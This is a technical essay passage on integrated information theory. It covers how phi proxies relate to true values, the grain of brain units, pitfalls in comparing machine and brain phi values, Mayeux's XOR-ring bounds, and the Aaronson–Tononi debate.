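Barrett and colleagues object to calling values like these approximations to phi, as researchers often do. They say that A approximates B only if both are well-defined and one can put a limit on how far apart they might be. Newton's theory of gravity gives an approximate path for a rocket, because Einstein's theory gives a more accurate one and physicists can calculate the largest possible difference. A country's economic output is only a *proxy* for its standard of living, because the two tend to go together but no formula connects them.

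On this definition, every brain measure described above is a proxy. Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ isn't defined for a brain at all, because brain signals have a memory. Even if a complete micro table solved that problem, the second requirement would remain. In work by He and colleagues, one unrecorded unit out of four could leave φs almost entirely undetermined, and brain recordings miss billions of units.

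Leung and colleagues used PyPhi, the official IIT software, because, they write, a rigorous assessment of IIT has to use the theory's own measures instead of proxies. PyPhi gives the exact Φ of the table they entered. How that value relates to the fly's Φ is unknown, because the table describes four thresholded voltages and not the fly's brain.

The evidence linking PCI to phi comes from small networks of logic gates, where researchers could calculate both PCI-like measures and an older version of phi. Barrett and colleagues accept this as a proof of principle, but they see no way to extend it to a realistic model of a whole brain. They add that such proxies capture at most two of IIT's six properties, integration and information. PCI doesn't measure exclusion, for example, so it can't help decide whether a derived variable or its constituents should count under IIT.

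Zaeemzadeh and Tononi also want proper approximations. To help supply the missing limits, they prove upper bounds on the integrated information of distinctions and relations in a system of a given size. These bounds grow faster than exponentially as units are added. They therefore expect a densely connected lattice, like the one at the back of the cerebral cortex, to have a vastly higher Φ than the cerebellum, which they think splits into many small complexes. If the difference is that large, even a very rough estimate could reveal it.

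An upper bound is a promising way around the need for exact values, but it only limits how high Φ could be for a network of a certain size. Showing that the back of the cortex really has a high Φ would also require a lower bound, which depends on knowing the region's units and how they affect one another.

### Can proxies still test the theory?

IIT's developers argue that experiments with proxies for phi can support the theory. They say it predicts in advance which brain changes should accompany a loss of consciousness, and that these experiments have confirmed its predictions. Barrett and colleagues partly agree. They think the perturbational complexity index (PCI) gives some validation to IIT's integration and information axioms, and that nobody would have invented it without some version of the theory.

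If these measurements can support IIT, they can also count against it. The researchers who developed IIT expect Φ to be high toward the back of the cortex and low in much of the prefrontal cortex. Nemirovsky and colleagues found the clearest effect of sedation in the frontoparietal network and state that their results don't support the idea of a hot zone at the back. Onoda and Akama also located the main complex within the frontoparietal network. By contrast, a 2025 scanning study by Onoda and others found that during NREM sleep Φ fell in the posterior cortex but did not change significantly in prefrontal networks. A defender of IIT can dismiss the unfavorable results by arguing that a blood-oxygen signal is a poor proxy, but that objection would apply equally to the favorable ones.

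Some tests avoid the problem because they don't need a phi value. Barrett and colleagues describe one from INTREPID, a collaboration between supporters of rival theories. According to IIT, neurons that are silent but able to fire contribute to an experience, so disabling them should change it, even though their activity stays the same. Most other theories would predict no change. The experiment is imperfect because neurons that researchers call inactive still fire a little, but a positive result would support one of IIT's most distinctive claims.

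### What could fix the grain of the brain's units

The brain's units might be synapses, neurons, minicolumns or something else. Researchers could narrow this down by testing IIT's claim that finer details matter to an experience only if they change a unit's state. If the units were minicolumns, for example, a person shouldn't notice a change in the timing of a few spikes if every minicolumn's state stayed the same.

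If people noticed such a change, that would be strong evidence against minicolumns with that mapping. Not noticing one would be weaker evidence, because a person may fail to report a small change in experience and nobody yet knows which firing patterns would count as "on". The experiment would also require controlling small groups of neurons precisely in someone who can describe the result, which limits it to unusual cases such as patients with electrodes implanted for medical reasons.

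Marshall and colleagues note that people perceive stimuli less than about 30 milliseconds apart as simultaneous, and see smooth motion in a film shown at 30 frames per second. This suggests a time step of roughly 30 milliseconds, since units that updated faster would seem to allow finer distinctions. But the limit could lie in the eye or in early visual processing, before the part of the brain that IIT considers conscious.

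Another approach is to calculate phi at several time steps and look for the peak. In the mice's visual cortex, Φ was highest at around 40 to 50 milliseconds, which Onoda considers close to the limits of perception. But IIT selects units by φs, not Φ, and the result may also depend on how many neurons the probe recorded. If a group fires 14 spikes a second at random times, it is "on" in about half of all 50-millisecond windows. With twice as many neurons, and so twice as many spikes, it would be on in about half of all 25-millisecond windows. Groups that are nearly always on or nearly always off carry little information about each other, so the peak could shift with the number of neurons recorded.

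In the rats' frontal cortex, the results depended heavily on the window. During waking, Φ was still rising at 300 milliseconds, the longest window tested, so the study didn't find a peak. With windows shorter than 100 milliseconds, Φ was higher in NREM sleep than in waking, the reverse of what IIT predicts. Onoda attributes the longer time scale to the frontal cortex's role in holding information over time. That may be right, but Marshall and colleagues expect only one time scale to matter for a conscious subject. The best window for each region on its own may not be the best for a system that includes both.

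Comparing grains in the same piece of tissue would give more direct evidence. Researchers would stimulate single neurons in many combinations, build a transition table from the responses, and use it to derive the tables for groups of neurons and for longer time steps. The grain with the highest φs would be the best candidate among those tested. Researchers would start with a small circuit whose wiring is known, and Leung and colleagues suggest that maps of the fly's connections could reduce the number of cuts to check.

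## Comparing an engineered system's value with a brain's

Someone who claims that a machine has more phi than a brain is comparing two numbers, and each number depends on many choices. The comparison is sound only if it meets five conditions:

1. Both numbers are values of the same measure, in the same version.
2. The variables on both sides have passed the same tests for being units.
3. Researchers have compared each system with overlapping systems and other grains, so both numbers are maxima.
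4. Both transition tables come from the same procedure, which for IIT means intervention.
5. Each number belongs to a stated state, or both are averages over states taken in the same way.

Nobody has a φs or Φ for a whole brain, so no comparison between a machine and a brain can meet all five today.

### What each failure does to the number

Take an agent with three stored flags for mood, trust and energy. At each step, mood takes over the value of trust, trust takes over the value of energy, and energy takes over the value of mood. Each flag does this with probability 0.84 and otherwise takes the opposite value. If we treat the flags as units, all three follow the rule together with probability 0.84³ = 0.593. The cut at the weakest link makes two of the flags random, so under the 2023 formula

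φs = 0.593 × 2 × log₂ (0.84 / 0.5) = 0.89 ibits

in each of the eight states. Under the 2026 revision, φs is 0.75.

The choice of version matters more as the flags become more reliable. At a reliability of 0.99, φs is 1.91 under the 2023 formula but 0.04 under the revision. An engineer who made the flags more reliable could therefore report that integration had doubled or almost disappeared, depending on the version.

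If the flags share a processor, they aren't units, and the 0.89 describes the program's rules instead of the machine. The variables in a brain recording may not be units either, but the two errors don't cancel. The table for the four registers of the PQRS computer gave a Φ of 391.25, although no complex in that machine has a Φ above 6. A value calculated from a few brain signals could instead be far too low, because the recording leaves out nearly everything in the brain.

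Leaving out a variable can also reduce φs to zero. If an analyst studies only mood and trust, φs is zero because influence runs only from trust to mood. Skipping the search for a maximum has the opposite effect, because a set then keeps its positive value even when an overlapping set has a higher one.

A long recording of the three flags would give nearly the right table, because nothing outside the flags affects them and, at a reliability of 0.84, they soon pass through all eight states. Outside influences can affect a brain recording, so a table made from one has a source of error that a table taken from a program's rules lacks. Nobody knows whether this error raises or lowers phi.

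In less symmetrical systems, φs depends on the state. The unit that stays on with probability 0.95 and turns on from off with probability 0.60 has a φs of 0.18 when it is on and 0.33 when it is off. It is usually on, so its average over time is 0.19. Comparing one system's highest value with another's average could therefore make two identical units appear to differ, with one at 0.33 and the other at 0.19.

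### Measures that disagree

The flags showed two versions of φs moving in opposite directions, and simpler measures do this too. According to Barrett and colleagues, Mediano, Seth and Barrett studied several phi measures on simple models in 2019 and found that the same change in a model often raised one measure and lowered another. If one measure can rise while another falls for the same model, a value from one can't be used to rank a machine against a brain measured with the other.

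Integrated information can also be measured in many ways. *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) classifies the measures by three choices: how to approximate the system as separate parts (5 options), which probability distributions to compare (12 options) and how to measure the difference between them (7 options). This gives 420 combinations, but only a handful have the basic properties Tegmark requires.

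The choice of measure affects whether a value is zero. Of the 15 measures Tegmark lists in detail, only four, including the one from IIT 3.0, are zero whenever influence between two parts runs in just one direction. A feed-forward program could score above zero on most of the others, although its value under IIT would be zero.

Even a single measure from a single version of IIT may give more than one value for the same system. Hanson and Walker describe this problem for IIT 3.0 in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* (2023). To calculate Φ, one has to find the cause and effect that each subset of units specifies most strongly. Sometimes several candidates tie, and the choice between them changes the rest of the calculation. Hanson and Walker wrote an algorithm that finds every value of Φ the definition permits for a system. For some systems these include both zero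 and positive values, so whether the system counts as conscious in a given state depends on how one breaks the ties.

Barrett and Mediano argue that if Φ is identical to the level of consciousness, no other formula should be consistent with IIT's axioms. The history of revisions suggests that the axioms have not yet determined one formula. Values for an engineered system and a brain can be made comparable by stating the version of Φ and the rule for ties, and applying both to each system, but this doesn't show that the chosen formula is the right one.

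### Why size misleads

Larger systems can have much higher values. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi give limits for systems of on-off units, using the definitions of IIT 4.0 from before the 2026 revision. For *N* units, φs can be at most *N*(*N* − 1), the number of connections between different units. Φ can grow far faster because it includes relations, and any group of distinctions might form a relation. *N* units have 2^*N* − 1 subsets that might be distinctions, which allows up to

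2^(2^*N* − 1) − 1

relations. The last column of this table adds their limits for distinctions and relations.

| Units | Largest φs | Most relations | Upper limit on Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 37 |
| 3 | 6 | 127 | 1,306 |
| 4 | 12 | 32,767 | about 559,000 |
| 5 | 20 | about 2.1 billion | about 5.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 6 | 30 | about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 3.4 × 10²⁰ |

The brain studies that calculated Φ used only four or five units, which limited the result whatever the size of the brain. Going from four units to five raises the limit on Φ by a factor of about 100,000.

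Systems can't reach the limits on Φ, because a higher value for one distinction can lower the values of others that share its parts. If every unit fully determines its own next state, for example, larger groups of units add nothing, and their integrated information is zero. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi prove that the distinctions of a system with more than one unit can't all be at their maximum. They also find that randomly connected systems can't reach very large sums for relations, while regular, densely connected grids are good candidates for reaching them. A design that scores highly in one state may not do so in another.

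A system with more units can have a higher φs, but does not necessarily have one. The PQRS computer has 117 units and a φs of zero, while a system of two units that swap states has a φs of 1.67.

### Twenty units with a Φ above 26 million

Upper limits don't show that any system comes close to them. In *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (October 2026), Mayeux proved a lower limit for a very simple design. The units form a ring, and each takes input from itself and the next two units clockwise. A unit turns on if an odd number of those three are on, and off otherwise, which is the three-input exclusive-or (XOR) rule.

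The rule makes the effect of a cut easy to calculate. If a unit loses even one of its inputs, it is equally likely to be on or off next, however many inputs remain. When all the units are on, the ring therefore loses exactly 1 ibit for each unit that a cut affects. Mayeux uses this to study every possible cut in rings of eight or more units, except those where the number of units is a multiple of three. (In those rings, several states lead to the same next state, which makes the past uncertain.) In every state of the rings studied, the whole ring has a φs of at least 4 and every smaller set of its units has less than 4, so the ring is a complex.

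The result for Φ covers only the state in which all the units are on. In that state, a ring of *N* units has a Φ of at least

2^(*N*²/8) / (2*N* × 2^*N*) − 1

where one rounds *N*²/8 down to a whole number. For 20 units this is about 26.8 million, and for 40 units it is more than 1.8 × 10⁴⁶. For 11 units or fewer, the formula gives a negative number and is no help.

Relations make these numbers so large. Every run of three or more neighboring units is a distinction. In a ring of 20, at least 81 of these runs include any particular unit, and any two or more of them overlap at that unit and form a relation. That makes about 2.4 × 10²⁴ relations, so Φ is enormous even if each contributes very little. The true value is probably far higher than the formula's, since Mayeux chose the constants to keep the proof simple.

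Language models wrote much of the formal proof, and Mayeux checked it with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. Mistakes in the reasoning are therefore unlikely. But the proof takes the units as given and compares the ring only with smaller sets of them. IIT's exclusion postulate also requires considering macro units, which the proof doesn't do. The ring is also deterministic, so under the 2026 revision its φs is zero and it isn't a complex at this grain.

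φs decides whether the ring is a complex, and Φ has no part in that decision. If the 20 units belonged to a larger device with a higher φs, the ring would have no consciousness of its own according to IIT, however high its Φ. The two quantities can also grow very differently. Between 20 and 40 units, the proven minimum for Φ rises by a factor of nearly 10³⁹, while the proven minimum for φs stays at 4.

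The ring also shows that having many units doesn't guarantee a positive φs. If we remove two neighboring units from a ring of 40, no path leads all the way around. Influence among the remaining 38 then runs in only one direction, so their φs is zero.

### Aaronson's objection and Tononi's reply

If Φ measures the quantity of consciousness, a few dozen switches could have an immense amount of it. Aaronson raised this kind of objection in 2014 in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. His main example is a system that multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix, a calculation related to the codes that DVD players use to correct errors. Every large group of outputs depends on every large group of inputs, so the system can't be divided into two large parts that are nearly independent.

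Under an early definition of Φ, one version of this system has a Φ equal to half its total information content. Aaronson argues that with a list of about 10¹⁴ numbers, this value would exceed any plausible limit for the human brain, and a longer list would raise it further. Networks in which each element has only a few connections can have the same property.

In Aaronson's first version of the system, every way of dividing it in two tied for the weakest link, but Φ could differ by a factor of up to half the length of the list depending on which division was used. To get a single value, he had to duplicate rows of the matrix. This made the system less integrated in the ordinary sense but gave it a large Φ.

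He accepts that a high Φ may be necessary for consciousness but denies that it is sufficient. He thinks almost the only way to test such a theory is to check whether it agrees with common sense about clear cases, such as that people are conscious and rocks aren't. By that test, a theory that makes an error-correcting circuit more conscious than a person has failed.

Tononi replied in *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider*, which Aaronson quotes and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted the consequence and went further, agreeing that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. Aaronson estimates that the Φ of such a grid grows with the square root of the number of gates, so it has no upper limit.

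Tononi first argues that science often overturns common sense, as it did when people learned that the Earth orbits the Sun. Aaronson replies that nobody would trust a new definition of temperature that made boiling water colder than ice, because such clear cases are how we know what "temperature" refers to. He thinks people and toasters are the equivalent clear cases for "consciousness".

Tononi also argues that facts about the brain should be the primary test of IIT. The cerebellum has more than four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, yet removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. IIT explains this by the lack of connections between the cerebellum's modules. Aaronson points out that the cerebellum might have its own consciousness, which the person would know nothing about. Tononi treats it as largely uncontroversial that our consciousness doesn't depend on the cerebellum.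 Aaronson argues that if this lets the cerebellum's lack of consciousness count as evidence for IIT, a grid's lack of consciousness should be able to count against it.

I think this objection is fair, although the two cases aren't quite equal. A patient without a cerebellum can report that little has changed, which is evidence about their own experience. A comparison with the grid would need evidence about whether the cerebellum itself had an experience, which the patient's report doesn't provide.

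Tononi's last argument starts from the experience of looking at a blank screen. The experience seems empty but has a lot of structure, since each point is above or below the others, and near them or far from them. Tononi holds that a grid's causal connections have the same structure. Aaronson replies that seeing a wall is different from being one. He adds that looking at a rope also involves a rich order of points, yet the older version of Φ stays tiny for a single line of gates, however many gates it has.

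Mayeux's ring complicates this last point, because it is also one-dimensional but has an enormous Φ. The results don't conflict, since the older Φ measured irreducibility, which φs now measures, and the ring's φs may be modest too. But IIT 4.0 measures the quantity of consciousness by a different Φ, so under the 2023 definitions a closed loop of gates could have a great deal of consciousness without any two-dimensional grid.

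### Several quantities instead of one

Barrett and colleagues propose a way to make the grid less troubling. They describe a state of consciousness by several quantities, for example:

- the average of Φ over time, as the intensity of consciousness
- how much the cause-effect structure varies over time, as the amount of change in what the system experiences
- the complexity of that structure, as the complexity of the experience

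An inactive grid would have a high average Φ, no variation and very little complexity. At most, it would experience an empty space in which nothing happened. Mayeux's ring would have a similar profile when all its units are on, because three ones always produce another one, so the ring never leaves that state, and every unit has the same connections.

This would prevent anyone from ranking the ring above a person on Φ alone. The person would have far more variation and complexity, so neither would be ahead on every quantity. It would also affect comparisons between machines and brains, because a single reading of Φ covers one moment, while two of the three quantities require readings over time.

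Barrett and colleagues go further and say that an inactive grid would have an experience when someone first assembled it, but no further experiences while it stayed inactive. I don't see how this follows from IIT 4.0. In that theory, Φ depends on a system's present state and transition table. Both stay the same in an inactive grid, so its experience should continue.

Even without that claim, the proposal reduces the problem from "a grid is more conscious than we are" to "a grid has an intense experience of nothing". Barrett and colleagues admit this is still counterintuitive. They also doubt that quantities from the cause-effect structure can capture everything that matters, such as a sense of self or the capacity to suffer. Someone worried about a machine's welfare would therefore learn little from any of these numbers.

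### A hypothetical report

Suppose a company announces that its game agent, which has three engineered variables, has a phi of 0.9, higher than the 0.4 that researchers obtained from a recording of a player's brain.

The announcement doesn't specify a measure, so 0.9 could be fairly low or close to the maximum. Under the 2023 formula, three units can have a φs of up to 6, and one flag that keeps its state 96% of the time would reach 0.9 on its own. Under the 2026 revision, a single flag that is equally likely to keep either state can't exceed 0.427. In one class of three-unit systems that Mayner and colleagues study, intrinsic information never exceeds 1 ibit, so a φs of 0.9 would be close to the maximum.

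The 0.4 is just as unclear. If it is a PCI, it suggests that the player was conscious, but PCI and φs have no common scale. If it is a Φ from IIT 3.0 for four recorded signals, it comes from a different version of the theory than φs and probably measures a different quantity.

Now suppose the company says that its agent is the one with flags for mood, trust and energy, and that 0.9 is the rounded φs from the 2023 formula. Its table covers all eight states, and φs is the same in each. For the agent, this meets the condition of stating the measure and state. But the flags are values in an ordinary computer, where each flag influences the next through a shared processor, and nobody has shown that the flags are units. The company also hasn't compared the flags with the hardware that stores them.

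Recalculating the brain value with the same formula would fix only one problem. The variables would still be signals that nobody has tested as units, the table would still come from observation, and the researchers still would not have searched for a maximum.

The company can conclude that a network with the agent's rules would have a φs of 0.89 under the 2023 formula if its three flags were real units. It can't conclude that the agent is more integrated or more conscious than the player's brain. It also can't conclude that the agent has less phi than the brain, because the brain's value is unknown.

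The company could go further by building the agent's rules from three directly connected physical elements. It would then need to show that each element is a unit and that no overlapping system or other grain has a higher φs. If so, IIT would count the three elements as a complex. Even then, the complex's quantity of consciousness would be its Φ, which can't exceed about 1,306 for three units.

### Comparisons that can be sound

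Upper and lower limits on Φ can settle some comparisons without exact values. The ring of 20 has a Φ of at least 26.8 million when all its units are on, while the Φ of a four-unit system cannot exceed about 559,000. The ring therefore has a higher Φ than any system of three or four units, under the same definitions. A similar proof could in principle rank a brain region above a small machine, but nobody has the lower limit for the brain region that the proof would need.

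Researchers can also compare two engineered systems directly when the designers know every rule. The study of PQRS and the computer that simulates it applied the same measure to both systems, took both tables from known designs, and searched each system for complexes. Its result depends on the version of IIT, but the study didn't have to compare a complete table with a recording.

Comparing one system under two conditions is easier still, provided the variables, time step and formula stay fixed. In the three-flag agent, an engineer could replace the rule for energy with a coin flip and leave the other two rules alone. Influence would then run only from energy to trust to mood, and φs would fall from 0.89 to zero. Nothing else would have changed, so the engineer could attribute the fall to the removed link. This would be a useful finding about the network the rules describe, even if the flags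 aren't units in the computer.

Mayner and colleagues compare φs in a six-unit network as they vary how deterministic it is. φs is highest at an intermediate setting, where the network has alternatives but still favors a particular state. At low settings the network splits into pairs, so researchers have to repeat the search for complexes under each condition, even when they keep the variables fixed.

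The same approach works for comparing a person before and during anesthesia. Researchers can choose the electrodes, thresholds, time step and length of recording before seeing the results, and keep them the same for both conditions. A reliable difference would then show that the recorded activity had changed in whatever way the measure detects. To attribute the difference to integration, they would also have to rule out simpler causes, such as a lower firing rate. They could first check whether the measure usually rises and falls with φs in small models for which they can calculate φs exactly.
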